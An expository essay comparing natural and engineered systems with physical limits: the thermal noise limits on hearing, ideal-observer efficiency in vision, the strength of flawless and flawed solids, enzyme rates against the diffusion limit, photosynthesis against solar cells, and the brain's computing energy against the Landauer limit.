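People hear best at about 1,000 to 4,000 cycles per second, where the quietest sound they can detect has a pressure of about 2 × 10^−5 pascals, which defines zero on the decibel scale. *How Exceptional Is the Ear?* (Bergevin, Freeman and Coffin, 2025) reports that the eardrum moves about one picometre at this pressure, a hundredth of the diameter of a hydrogen atom.

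A sound at threshold carries about 10^−12 watts per square metre, so an eardrum of half a square centimetre receives 5 × 10^−17 watts. If the ear adds up the sound over 0.2 seconds, it needs an estimated 10^−17 joules to detect it, or roughly 2,000 kT. Hecht's observers needed 2 to 6 × 10^−17 joules of light at the front of the eye, so the two senses have similar energy thresholds. Older experiments cited in *The physics of hearing* put the threshold of hearing at only a few tens of kT. By either estimate, the energy spreads over many of the ear's sensory cells, while a photon delivers all of its 95 kT to a single molecule.

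These sensory cells are called hair cells, because each has a bundle of fine bristles that bends when sound moves the surrounding fluid. Heat shakes the bundle too. If it behaves like a spring with stiffness κ, its typical thermal movement is

x = √(kT / κ)

If a hair bundle has a stiffness of 10^−3 newtons per metre, the figure Bialek used, its thermal movement is about 2 nanometres. Measurements on bundles from frogs and turtles give 3 to 4 nanometres. A sound at the threshold of hearing moves the membrane under the hair cells by only about 0.1 nanometres, so the thermal movement is at least ten times as large as the signal.

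People can still hear the sound because the ear combines many measurements. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so averaging 400 independent ones would reduce the error from a thermal movement of 2 nanometres to 0.1 nanometres. A tone repeats thousands of times a second and moves many cells together, and each part of the ear responds mainly to a narrow range of frequencies, which excludes noise at other frequencies. Bergevin and colleagues therefore call the popular claim that the ear detects signals below the thermal noise "unclear". Nobody has measured the thermal movement of a bundle in a living mammal's ear, and the calculation treats the bundle as a passive spring, although a living ear uses energy to amplify sounds.

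The random motion of air molecules also presses on the eardrum. Harrison (2009), in *Sivian and White revisited*, calculated that this noise has about half the pressure of a sound at the usual threshold of hearing, counting all frequencies from roughly 1,900 to 13,400 cycles per second. A textbook passage quoted on Physics Stack Exchange counts a band only 1,000 cycles per second wide and puts the noise 18 decibels below the threshold, or about an eighth of its pressure. The narrow band is a fairer comparison for a pure tone, because the ear filters out most other frequencies. By that calculation, a more sensitive ear of the same size could hear tones up to 18 decibels fainter before the noise of the air masked them.

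### Bialek's general claim

In a 1987 review, the physicist William Bialek argued that the senses, as a general principle, perform near the physical limits. *Optimization principles and the physical limits to biological function* (Bialek, 2004) lists the evidence: eyes that count single photons, ears that detect vibrations about as large as thermal movement, chemical sensors that count single molecules, and heat sensors that register changes of thousandths of a degree. Bialek extended the claim to the brain's processing of sensory signals.

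His best evidence for this extension comes from flies. He and a colleague recorded from a motion-sensitive neuron four layers of cells behind the fly's light receptors, and found that its signals were precise enough to reveal movements about ten times smaller than the blur of the eye's lenses. This is consistent with the diffraction limit, which applies to telling two points apart. The photons from one point land all over its blurred disc, but the average of 100 landing places locates the point ten times as precisely as a single one. The fly's precision came close to the limit set by the blur and the random arrival of photons. People can also judge positions more finely than the blur of their eyes, an ability called hyperacuity.

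The claim fits other tasks badly. *Human Wavelength Discrimination of Monochromatic Light Explained by Optimal Wavelength Decoding* describes it as well known that people distinguish colours much less precisely than the random arrival of photons would allow. Legge, Kersten and Burgess (1987), in *Contrast discrimination in noise*, describe even the best human detection of a faint target on a plain background as far short of ideal. Bialek accepted in 2002 that the brain does some tasks better than others. The claim is therefore strongest for the receptors and has to be tested task by task for later stages of processing.

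### How much of the information people use

To test a visual task in this way, researchers calculate the performance of an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the information in an image. Tjan, Braje and colleagues (1995), in *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise*, did this for four simple shapes: a wedge, a cone, a cylinder and a pyramid. They drew each shape from eight viewpoints, which made 32 images, and added random variations in brightness like the snow on an old television. The ideal observer is a program that works in four steps:

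1. It stores a clean copy of each of the 32 images.
2. It compares the noisy image with each copy, pixel by pixel, and adds up the squared differences to get a distance, d².
3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−d² / 2σ²), where σ is the strength of the noise, so that closer matches count for much more.
4. It adds up the weights of the eight views of each shape and picks the shape with the largest total.

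The researchers then found the contrast at which a person names the shape correctly 79% of the time, and the contrast at which the program does. Efficiency is the square of the ratio between them:

efficiency = (ideal observer's contrast / person's contrast)²

If the program needs a contrast of 1% and the person needs 4%, the person's efficiency is (1/4)², or about 6%. The ratio is squared because averaging reduces noise in proportion to the square root of the number of pixels, so an observer who uses only a sixteenth of the pixels needs four times the contrast. An efficiency of 6% therefore means that the person does as well as an ideal observer that can use only 6% of the image.

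People come much closer to the ideal on simple patterns than on objects. Arthur Burgess and colleagues showed in 1981 that observers who had to say which of several places held a simple target in noise had an average efficiency of about 50%, and at best 70%. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* gives these figures and reports nearly 80% for its own five observers, who had to find a blurred spot anywhere in an image. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* puts efficiency at 20% for both seeing a brief striped pattern and hearing a short tone. The table's figures for letters and objects come from Tjan and colleagues.

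| Task, in noise | Efficiency | Contrast a person needs, as a multiple of the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a blurred spot | about 80% | 1.1 |
| Choosing which place holds a target | about 50% | 1.4 |
| Naming a letter | 12.5–16.3% | 2.5–2.8 |
| Naming a shape from a small silhouette | 7.8% | 3.6 |
| Naming a shape from a large silhouette | 4.5% | 4.7 |
| Naming a shaded shape | 3.3% | 5.5 |
| Naming a shape from a line drawing | 2.7% | 6.1 |

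The figures for letters and shapes come from only two people, who both co-wrote the study. The letter results agree with the 12% to 20% found earlier by Denis Pelli's group. Most of the inefficiency does not come from random noise inside the observer, because the researchers added enough noise to the images to swamp it. They considered the size of the shapes, uncertainty about where in the image to look, and poor ability to detect that a shape was there more important. *Human efficiency for recognizing and detecting low-pass filtered objects* (Braje, Tjan and Legge, 1995) tested whether people were failing to use the fine detail, but removing it did not improve efficiency.

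Pelli's group has a different explanation, which also covers letters. In *The remarkable inefficiency of word recognition*, Pelli, Farell and Moore (2003) point out that people detect a striped pattern one part at a time, so their efficiency is inversely proportional to the number of stripes. Recognising the whole pattern at once would be far more efficient. According to *Grouping in object recognition*, people read in the same way, detecting many simple features in each letter even after reading a billion letters over a lifetime, so practice has evidently not removed the headroom.

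Training may narrow the gap between human and ideal performance for some objects. In *Object classification for human and ideal observers*, Liu, Knill and Kersten trained people on 11 views of a bent wire and found efficiencies of up to 20% when they later matched noisy views to the wire.

The ideal observer is a program that has exact copies of all 32 images and knows how strong the noise is, while a person has only a memory of the images. The measured headroom therefore includes the benefit of a perfect memory. It disappears when the images are clear, because people can tell a cone from a pyramid every time in good light.

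### Instruments of a different design

Fewer than one in ten of the photons that reached the eye in Hecht's experiment triggered a rod. The best superconducting detectors register more than nine in ten. These detectors use an extremely thin wire cooled to within a few degrees of absolute zero, which also suppresses false signals from heat. A single photon briefly destroys the wire's superconductivity and produces a voltage pulse. Behind a human pupil, such a detector would need roughly a tenth of the light the eye needs to collect the same number of signals, so the eye has about tenfold headroom as a collector of photons, even though no receptor could respond to less light than a rod does.

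A telescope obeys the same diffraction formula as the eye but has a much larger D. When both are close to their diffraction limits, which for the telescope requires correcting for atmospheric blurring, a mirror 10 metres wide can separate points about 3,300 times closer together than a 3-millimetre pupil can. The mirror also collects about two million times as much light as a pupil fully open in the dark, and a camera can add up that light for hours.

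Microphones are closer to the ear in sensitivity. Good recording microphones produce noise equivalent to a sound of roughly 5 to 20 decibels, and the quietest laboratory models reach about zero, near the threshold of hearing. The comparison is rough, because engineers add up a microphone's noise over all audible frequencies, while the threshold applies to a single tone. The quietest models have diaphragms with several times the area of an eardrum. *Using a Retro-Reflective Membrane and Laser Doppler Vibrometer*, which describes a device that picks up sound from a distance, notes that a larger membrane can measure quieter sounds but may cover a narrower range of frequencies.

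Heat limits these devices too, and how much depends on their design. *Analytic Optimization of Cantilevers for Photoacoustic Gas Sensor with Capacitive Transduction* analyses a sensor that detects gases by sound, in which the thermal movement of a vibrating part depends on its temperature, mass and damping and on the range of frequencies the sensor covers, all of which designers can change. The LIGO detectors in the United States, which first registered a gravitational wave in 2015, are an extreme case. Each compares the lengths of two four-kilometre arms by bouncing laser light between mirrors. The wave changed those lengths by about 4 × 10^−18 metres, some 250,000 times less than an eardrum moves at the threshold of hearing. The mirrors weigh 40 kilograms each and hang on glass fibres with very little friction, so most of their thermal movement is at frequencies away from those of the waves.

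LIGO is unsuited to the ear's job because it needs kilometres of vacuum pipe and detects only tiny changes. An ear fits inside the skull and handles sounds from the threshold of hearing up to a trillion times that energy. It had to evolve to meet all these demands with warm, wet tissue, much as natural materials had to evolve from the substances available.

Whether a sense is near the limit therefore depends on which parts of its design we hold fixed. A single rod can detect one photon, which is the limit. In daylight, diffraction blur sets the limit for an eye with a 3-millimetre pupil, and a person with good eyesight is within about 30% of it. If we keep the pupil but allow a different retina, there is a tenfold gap between the human eye and the limit in the dark. If we also allow a larger opening, the limit depends on the size of the telescope.

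## Materials and enzymes: natural and engineered products against physical limits

A solid can be no stronger than the bonds between its atoms allow. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, can work no faster than it meets the molecules it acts on. These limits apply to both natural and engineered products, so we can compare the two on one scale.

### The strength of a flawless solid

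Strength is the largest pull a material can bear per unit of cross-section. One gigapascal (GPa) is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms hanging from each square millimetre. Stiffness, measured in the same unit, is how strongly a material resists stretching. Steel has a stiffness of about 200 GPa, so a pull of 0.2 GPa stretches it by a thousandth of its length.

To break a flawless solid, the pull has to separate a whole layer of atoms from the next one. As the layers move apart, the force between them rises to a peak and then falls away. If it follows a sine curve, the approximation that *Classical Fracture Mechanics Approaches* also starts from, the strength is

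σ = (2/π) × E × s

where E is the stiffness and s is how far the bonds have stretched when the force peaks. Typical values of s are 15% to 25%, which put the strength between a tenth and a sixth of the stiffness. Engineers usually take a tenth.

A tenth of steel's stiffness is 20 GPa. Ordinary structural steel breaks at about 0.5 GPa, a fortieth of that, and strong steel wire at 1.5 GPa or more. Whiskers of nearly perfect iron crystal, a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, have reached about 13 GPa.

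Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, comes much closer to its limit. In *Measurement of the Elastic Properties and Intrinsic Strength of Monolayer Graphene* (2008), Lee, Wei and colleagues pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope into small suspended sheets until they broke. From the forces, they inferred that a sheet stretched by a fraction s pulls back with 340s − 690s² newtons per metre of width. This force peaks at about 42 newtons per metre, when the sheet is stretched by about 25%. Dividing by the thickness of one layer, 0.335 nanometres, gives a strength of about 125 GPa, close to the published 130 GPa. That is about 13% of graphene's stiffness of 1,000 GPa, as the formula predicts for a solid without flaws.

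### Why real solids are weaker

Most solids contain flaws. In a 1921 study of glass, the British engineer A. A. Griffith showed how much these flaws affect strength. According to Knott (2015), all later attempts to quantify the fracture strength of real materials derive from that study.

In Griffith's argument, a growing crack releases energy as the stretched material around it relaxes, but uses energy to create new surfaces. The energy used is proportional to the crack's length, while the energy released is proportional to the square of the length. Under any given tension, a crack longer than a certain length therefore keeps growing by itself, and the breaking strength is inversely proportional to the square root of the crack's length.

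Griffith tested this by making cracks in thin glass bulbs and bursting them with pressure from inside. A bulb with a crack 3.8 millimetres long broke at 0.0060 GPa, and one with a crack 22.6 millimetres long broke at 0.0025 GPa. The second crack was about six times as long, and the bulb was 2.4 times weaker, which is roughly the square root of six.

The same rule gives the size of flaws too small to see. Griffith's glass without deliberate cracks broke at 0.17 GPa, nearly 70 times the strength of the second bulb. Its worst flaw must therefore have been nearly 70² times shorter than the crack in that bulb, or about five thousandths of a millimetre long.

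A thin fibre has no room for a large flaw across it, and a short piece is less likely to contain a bad one. Griffith's glass rods one millimetre thick broke at 0.17 GPa, but fibres 0.0033 millimetres thick held 3.4 GPa, 20 times as much. Extending the trend to zero thickness gave about 11 GPa, or 18% of the stiffness of glass. Some freshly drawn fibres as thick as half a millimetre held up to 6 GPa, but they lost most of that strength within hours. Griffith thought the molecules were slowly rearranging themselves, but later researchers attributed the loss more to scratches and moisture from the air.

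Metals usually fall short of their theoretical strength because their crystals contain dislocations, lines along which the rows of atoms don't match up. A dislocation lets one layer slide over another a row at a time, which takes much less force than moving the whole layer at once.

### Natural and engineered fibres

The table gives typical values. Toughness is the energy a material absorbs before it breaks. Dragline silk is the thread a spider hangs from, and a carbon nanotube is a sheet of graphene rolled into a tube.

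| Material | Strength (GPa) | Strength per weight (GPa per g/cm³) | Toughness (megajoules per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendon | 0.15 | 0.12 | 7.5 |
| Bone | 0.16 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Spider dragline silk | 1.1 | 0.85 | 160 |
| High-strength steel wire | 1.5 | 0.19 | 6 |
| Kevlar | 3.6 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Carbon fibre | 4 | 2.2 | 25 |
| Carbon nanotubes, spun into a fibre | up to about 8 | about 5 | varies widely |
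| Carbon nanotube, single | about 100 | about 45 | about 6,000 |

Spider silk is about a quarter weaker than the steel wire for the same cross-section but more than four times as strong for the same weight. Kevlar is stronger than silk on both measures. Silk does best on toughness, because it stretches by more than a quarter before it breaks. The silk of Darwin's bark spider in Madagascar absorbs about twice the energy listed in the table.

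Even the comparison with steel depends on the grade of steel. Structural steel is a third as strong as the wire, but it can stretch by a fifth or more before breaking, so it absorbs about 100 megajoules per cubic metre, compared with 6 for the wire.

Single nanotubes are about as strong as graphene, but a fibre spun from billions of them has less than a tenth of that strength. Each tube is much shorter than the fibre, so the load passes between tubes through weak forces, and the tubes slide past each other. The strength of a single nanotube is therefore a poor guide to the strength of manufactured fibre. The toughness in the last row is a rough estimate, half the product of 100 GPa and a breaking stretch of 12%.

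The rule of a tenth also gives odd results for soft natural fibres. Dragline silk has a stiffness of about 10 GPa, which gives a strength limit of 1 GPa, and its measured strength slightly exceeds this. The limit is too low because much of silk's stretch comes from the uncoiling of tangled protein chains, which makes the fibre far less stiff than the chains themselves. A limit based on fully straightened chains would be many times higher, leaving silk plenty of headroom.

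The ranking changes again if the material has to resist bending. For a square beam of a given length, resistance to bending is proportional to E × b⁴, where b is the width, and weight is proportional to ρ × b², where ρ is the density. The lightest beam of a given stiffness is therefore made from the material with the highest √E / ρ. For a rod that only has to resist stretching, the best material has the highest E / ρ.

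| Material | Stiffness (GPa) | Density (g/cm³) | E / ρ (stretching) | √E / ρ (bending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 200 | 7.8 | 26 | 1.8 |
| Wood, along the grain | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 6.3 |

For the same weight, a steel rod resists stretching slightly better than a wooden one, but a wooden beam can match a steel beam's stiffness in bending at less than a third of the weight. In 2004, Ulrike Wegst and Michael Ashby used formulas for such comparisons to assess natural materials. Wood's advantage in bending suits a tree trunk, which mostly has to resist bending in the wind.

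### How fast an enzyme can work

An enzyme has to meet a molecule before it can change it, and both drift at random through water. If an enzyme were a sphere of radius R and reacted with every molecule that touched it, the reaction rate would be

k = 4π × D × R × N

where D describes how quickly the molecules spread and N is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole. With typical values (R = 2 nanometres and D = 10^−9 square metres per second), k is about 1.5 × 10^10 per molar per second. In other words, in a solution containing one mole per litre, each enzyme would meet 15 billion molecules a second.

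A real enzyme reacts only at its active site, a pocket that covers a small part of its surface, so the practical limit is lower. *Enzymes for Which kcat/Km Is Close to the Diffusion-Controlled Limit*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological measurements, gives this limit as 10^8 to 10^9.

Biochemists compare enzymes with the diffusion limit using the ratio kcat / KM, on which an enzyme's speed depends when the molecules it acts on are scarce. The turnover number, kcat, is how many molecules one enzyme converts per second when it has as many as it can handle. KM is the concentration of those molecules at which it works at half that speed. The first three enzymes in the table come from a CSB/SJU teaching table, *Enzymes with kcat/Km values close to diffusion controlled*.

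| Enzyme | kcat (per second) | KM (molar) | kcat / KM (per molar per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crotonase | 5,700 | 2 × 10^−5 | 2.8 × 10^8 |
| Fumarase | 800 | 5 × 10^−6 | 1.6 × 10^8 |
| Catalase | 40,000,000 | 1.1 | 4 × 10^7 |
| Average enzyme | about 10 | about 10^−4 | about 10^5 |

Catalase converts 50,000 times as many molecules per second as fumarase when both have plenty of substrate, but fumarase is closer to the diffusion limit because it works well even when its substrate is very scarce.

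The last row comes from *The Moderately Efficient Enzyme* (Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues, 2011), which compiled published measurements for several thousand enzymes. At 10^5, the average enzyme is 1,000 to 10,000 times below the limit, so only one encounter with a substrate molecule in several thousand leads to a reaction. The median turnover number is about 10 per second, and about 60% of values lie between 1 and 100, according to BioNumbers' *Median turnover number for the entire data set of enzymes*. The measurements come from test tubes in many laboratories, and biochemists did not choose the enzymes at random, but errors of a few-fold in either direction would not close a gap of several thousand-fold.

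Textbooks often call the fastest enzymes "perfect". The Sandwalk blog post *Better Biochemistry* (2012) objects that the word makes other enzymes sound defective. It also points out that superoxide dismutase works faster than the diffusion limit. The enzyme's electric field draws the charged molecules it acts on towards its active site, whereas the usual calculation assumes that they arrive by chance alone.

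### Why most enzymes are slow

An enzyme usually works as one step in a chain of reactions. Suppose a chain has ten steps that each slow it equally. Doubling the speed of one enzyme then raises the chain's output by about 5%, and making it infinitely fast raises output by only 11%. If that enzyme is already 100 times faster than the others, speeding it up further can raise output by at most about 0.1%. An organism with a faster version gains almost nothing, so natural selection barely favors it. *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts* gives this weak selection as the likely main reason that most enzymes are far from the limit.

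Bar-Even and colleagues found that enzymes in central metabolism, the reactions that supply every cell with energy and raw materials, are on average about 30 times faster than enzymes that make specialised products such as pigments and toxins. Selection for speed is probably stronger in the reactions that a cell needs all the time.

Evolution can also fail to reach a better protein. A protein of 300 amino acids (the units of its chain) has about 10^390 possible versions. Kell and Roberts (2026), in *How far can you go?*, count 5,700 that differ from a given protein in one place, about 16 million that differ in two, and tens of billions that differ in three. Natural selection mostly tests changes one at a time and keeps those that help. If two changes help only in combination and each is harmful alone, a population may never acquire both.

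Kell and Roberts use a toy problem to show how hard blind search is. They scored a string of 100 letters, drawn from the 20 that stand for amino acids, by adding up the distances in the alphabet between neighbouring letters. The highest possible score is 2,376, from a string that alternates A and Y. A random string scored 771, and they extrapolated that the best of 10^15 randomly altered strings would score only about 1,533. A person who notices the pattern can write down the best string immediately. The toy problem exaggerates the difficulty for evolution, which builds on its successes instead of sampling at random, and nobody knows of such a simple pattern in real proteins.

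There is some evidence that natural selection still favors faster enzymes. *Harnessing Generative AI to Decode Enzyme Catalysis and Evolution for Enhanced Engineering* reports that generative models trained on natural proteins tend to assign higher probabilities to the sequences of faster enzymes. We would not expect this link if speed had made no difference to survival, so many enzymes may still be improving, though slowly.

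People have recently started to design enzymes that work about as well as the average natural one. In 2025 a group led by Sarel Fleishman at the Weizmann Institute in Israel used computers to design enzymes for the Kemp elimination, a reaction that no natural enzyme is known to have evolved to catalyze. One design reached a kcat / KM of 12,700, about 100 times better than earlier computer designs. A further change raised this to more than 10^5, with a turnover number of 30 per second. Both figures are close to the averages that Bar-Even and colleagues found for natural enzymes. The comparison somewhat overstates the designers' success, because the Kemp elimination is fairly easy to speed up. The best design is still about 1,000 times below the diffusion limit.

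### Leaves and solar cells

Plants and solar cells both have calculated limits on the share of sunlight they can turn into useful energy. *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (Blankenship, Tiede and Barber, 2011) starts from a limit of about 12% for plants making sugar. Plants can use only about half of the energy in sunlight, because their pigments absorb mainly visible light, and they lose part of what they absorb as heat. Further losses, including the energy plants burn to stay alive, reduce the limit to 4.6% for C3 plants such as wheat and rice, and 6% for C4 plants such as maize, which concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves.

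These figures apply only at 30 °C and 380 parts per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide, the conditions for which *What is the maximum efficiency with which photosynthesis can convert solar energy* (2008) calculated them. The advantage of C4 plants disappears as the concentration approaches 700 parts per million.

In a solar cell, light knocks electrons loose in a semiconductor. Photons below a threshold energy pass through, and those above it lose their excess energy as heat. These losses limit a cell with a single threshold to about 33% efficiency. Silicon's threshold is slightly off the optimum, and some of its loose electrons recombine before they can be used, so its limit is about 29.4%. A tandem cell stacks two materials with different thresholds, and pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026) gives its limit as up to 43%.

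| System | Limit | Achieved | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 crops, over a year | 4.6% | at most about 1% | 22% |
| C3 crops, at peak growth | 4.6% | 3.5% | 76% |
| C4 crops, at peak growth | 6% | 4.3% | 72% |
| Silicon cell | 29.4% | 28.29% | 96% |
| Tandem cell, silicon and perovskite | 43% | 35.5% | 83% |

The Chinese manufacturer Longi set the silicon record in September 2026 (Bellini, 2026, *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*). Records for small cells, like the strength of a single nanotube, can be misleading because performance may fall at larger sizes. *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (pv magazine, 2026) reports an efficiency of 28.0% for a cell made of perovskite, a newer material, but that cell measured only 0.05 square centimetres. A perovskite panel of 0.72 square metres reached 19.3%.

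A leaf stores energy, while a solar cell only produces electricity, so Blankenship and colleagues based their comparison on solar panels that split water to make hydrogen fuel. A panel with 18% efficiency loses about 5% of its output to the changing angle of the sun, and the equipment that splits the water is 80% efficient, which leaves 0.18 × 0.95 × 0.8, or 14%. Electrical mismatch between the panel and this equipment reduces this to 10% or 11%. The same calculation for the best silicon panel of 2026, at 26.4%, gives 14% to 16%, more than ten times the share of solar energy that a crop stores over a year.

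### What evolution was selecting for

Natural selection favours plants that leave more offspring, which are not necessarily those that store the most energy per square metre. A wild plant gains by shading its neighbours, even if its upper leaves absorb more light than they can use. In a field of identical plants, this wastes light that lower leaves could have used for growth. Farmers then bred crops for the part they harvest, not for efficient photosynthesis.

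Evolution could also only modify existing organisms, in steps that kept each generation alive. Photosynthesis uses two light-absorbing systems in series, and both absorb nearly the same colours. Blankenship and colleagues estimate that this competition cuts efficiency to almost half of what two systems tuned to different colours might achieve. Engineers who build tandem solar cells can avoid this competition by choosing materials with different absorption thresholds from the start.

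Engineers may be able to close part of this gap in crops. Zhu, Long and Ort (2010) argue that doubling grain yields may now be possible only by improving photosynthesis. But the gap does not measure human skill or the returns to thinking, because leaves evolved by natural selection, which does not reason or aim for the limit. A wheat plant at 1% could be far below what a good designer would achieve, or it could be close to the best plant that can also survive drought, insects and cold nights.

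Organisms make silk and bone under restrictions that manufacturers don't face. Spiders spin silk at ambient temperature from protein dissolved in water, while manufacturers spin Kevlar from concentrated sulphuric acid and bake carbon fibre at more than 1,000 °C. Bone also contains living cells that repair it, which carbon fibre does not.

The gap for an engineered product is a better guide to human skill, but only if the engineers were trying to close it. Manufacturers of silicon cells compete on efficiency, and the record of 28.29% could rise by only about 1.1 percentage points without a change in the material or the number of layers. Structural steel has only a fortieth of its theoretical strength, but this gap is a poorer guide to skill because builders want steel that is cheap, easy to weld and certain to bend visibly before it breaks. They would reject a much stronger steel that snapped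 without warning.

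## Computation: brains and chips against the limits on energy and speed

The energy efficiency of computing also has a physical limit, because discarding information always gives off some heat. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and a modern AI chip on about 1,000. Researchers can compare how much computing each does per joule and estimate how much more the limit would allow.

### The least heat from erasing a bit

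A bit is a piece of information with two possible values, 0 and 1. To erase it, a computer sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states of the memory become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible states to shrink, so the surroundings have to gain what the memory loses, and they do so by absorbing heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat this takes:

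E = kT ln 2

The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is kT ln 2, where kT is the same unit of thermal energy that limits eyes and ears and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature the limit is 2.97 × 10^−21 joules, so a blue-green photon carries enough energy to erase about 130 bits. According to *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026), 20 watts could power 6.7 × 10^21 erasures a second, or 78 billion for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. A neuron sends at most about 1,000 signals a second.

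The limit applies only to discarding information. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) gives the general rule that the minimum work equals kT times the fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the state is. Resetting a bit that was almost certainly 0 already therefore takes less than kT ln 2 of work. In principle, a computer that kept enough information to run every step backwards could avoid this work altogether. Nobody has built a practical computer of this kind, and ordinary chips discard information all the time.

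### How much the brain computes

To compare the brain with the limit, we need to know how much computing it does. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report measures computing in floating-point operations, each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation.

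Carlsmith compared four kinds of estimate:

- The mechanistic method asks how many operations a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the same tasks. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons. If each passes on a signal between once in ten seconds and once a second, and modelling a signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.
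- The functional method starts with a part of the brain that programs can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole.
- The limit method uses the brain's energy budget and the Landauer limit to set an upper bound.
- The communication method uses the amount of information that travels between neurons.

Carlsmith found a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second plausible for matching the human brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and put the probability that a computer would need more than 10^21 at less than 10%. These figures describe what would be enough for a computer with the right software, which may be very hard to write. They don't count the brain's own operations. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* warns that measuring nervous systems in floating-point operations may itself be a mistake.

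An operation is also a different unit from an erasure. A computer that adds two 32-bit numbers, keeps the sum and discards the originals has to erase about 32 bits, which takes at least 10^−19 joules. If the brain does 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts, each one uses 2 × 10^−14 joules, about 200,000 times that minimum. At 10^21 operations a second, each would have enough energy for fewer than seven erasures, too few for even one such addition, so the energy budget sets an upper bound on the brain's rate.

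The table compares the brain with Frontier, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2023, and Nvidia's B200, an AI chip that came into wide use in 2025.

| System | Operations per second | Power | Joules per operation | Erasures the same energy could pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (64-bit operations) | 1.7 × 10^18 | 21 million watts | 1.2 × 10^−11 | 4 billion |
| B200 (16-bit operations) | 2.5 × 10^15 | 1,000 watts | 4 × 10^−13 | 130 million |
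| Brain, low estimate | 10^13 | 20 watts | 2 × 10^−12 | 670 million |
| Brain, central estimate | 10^15 | 20 watts | 2 × 10^−14 | 7 million |
| Brain, high estimate | 10^17 | 20 watts | 2 × 10^−16 | 67,000 |

At Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain is 20 times more energy-efficient per operation than the chip. At the low estimate the chip is five times more efficient, and at the high estimate the brain is 2,000 times more efficient. The chip's figure is a peak rate that real programs seldom reach, so the comparison slightly favours the chip.

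In a model by Ma and Guo (2026), the brain works almost at the Landauer limit. In *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, they simulated neurons arranged in spheres, counted the repeating patterns of signals that the neurons could produce, and extended the result to the whole brain. Their highest estimate is 6.24 × 10^18 operations a second. They calculate that this much computing needs at least 2.37 watts, and that the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, 1.26 times the minimum.

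This result depends almost entirely on the estimate of how much the brain computes. The 2.37 watts correspond to 128 erasures per operation, as if each operation discarded two 64-bit numbers. With the same number of erasures and Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second, the minimum is 0.0004 watts, and the brain would be nearly 8,000 times above it. Ma and Guo's largest simulation had 15,600 neurons, and they describe their limit as only a rough reference.

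### Cells, neurons and memory chips

The comparison is more reliable for processes whose output researchers can count. A cell makes a protein by joining amino acids of 20 kinds in the order a gene specifies. Choosing one out of 20 takes at least kT × ln 20, or 1.24 × 10^−20 joules. The cell uses four molecules of ATP, its energy carrier, for each amino acid, or 3.17 × 10^−19 joules. Kempes and colleagues conclude that making proteins takes about 26 times the minimum energy. Copying DNA needs less energy in theory because each letter is chosen from only four, but the cell uses 12 ATP molecules per letter, 165 times the minimum.

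These ratios depend on what counts as information. The calculation ignores the work of gathering molecules from all over the cell into a single line. If we treat every molecule as distinct, the minimum energy rises by about 60% for proteins and tenfold for DNA, and both processes then use about 16 times the minimum. Whole cells can also be less efficient than their parts. The smallest bacteria use over ten times as much energy per useful amino acid as the largest ones, because most of the protein they make replaces damaged protein.

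Neurons are much further from the limit. Kempes and colleagues cite estimates that synapses use 100,000 to 100 million times the minimum energy. *Brain activity and cognition* describes measurements that found the blowfly visual system uses about 5 × 10^−14 joules per bit, or 17 million times the limit. It equates this with 10,000 ATP molecules, but at the energy per molecule that Kempes and colleagues use, 10,000 molecules supply only about 8 × 10^−16 joules, which is still more than 250,000 times the limit.

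Most of a neuron's energy goes on sending signals. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) estimated that a neuron uses more than 100 million times the energy limit for its work, and attributed 99.998% of this to communication within the neuron. With communication set aside, they predicted that one aspect of the computation would come close to the limit. *Dialog between artificial intelligence & natural intelligence* gives the main figures from Levy and Calvert's 2021 energy audit of the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as 0.1 watts for computing and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication.

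Chips can also use far more energy moving data than computing with it. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 2 × 10^−14 joules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 × 10^−9, roughly 64,000 times as much. The brain avoids much of this energy use because its synapses both store information and help compute. To know how much energy a better machine could save, we therefore need to know the least energy it takes to move a bit.

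### Is the brain near a practical limit?

Cannell (2022) argued in *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay that led to a long dispute, that the brain is already about as efficient as any conventional machine of its size and power could be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, had claimed that the brain uses about a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. If Yudkowsky is right, engineers could keep improving their hardware long after it matched the brain, whereas on Cannell's view they would already have made most of the possible improvement by then.

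Cannell's argument about energy has three parts:

1. A memory device that uses only kT ln 2 to hold a bit will lose it to random thermal motion about half the time. With about five times as much energy the error rate falls to 1%, and with about 50 times as much errors almost disappear.
2. A wire behaves like a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which spends this energy to pass the bit on. At that price, the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt.
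3. A synapse multiplies by letting many charged particles through at once, and random variation in their number blurs the result. An accuracy of 8 bits takes about 100,000 particles, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain.

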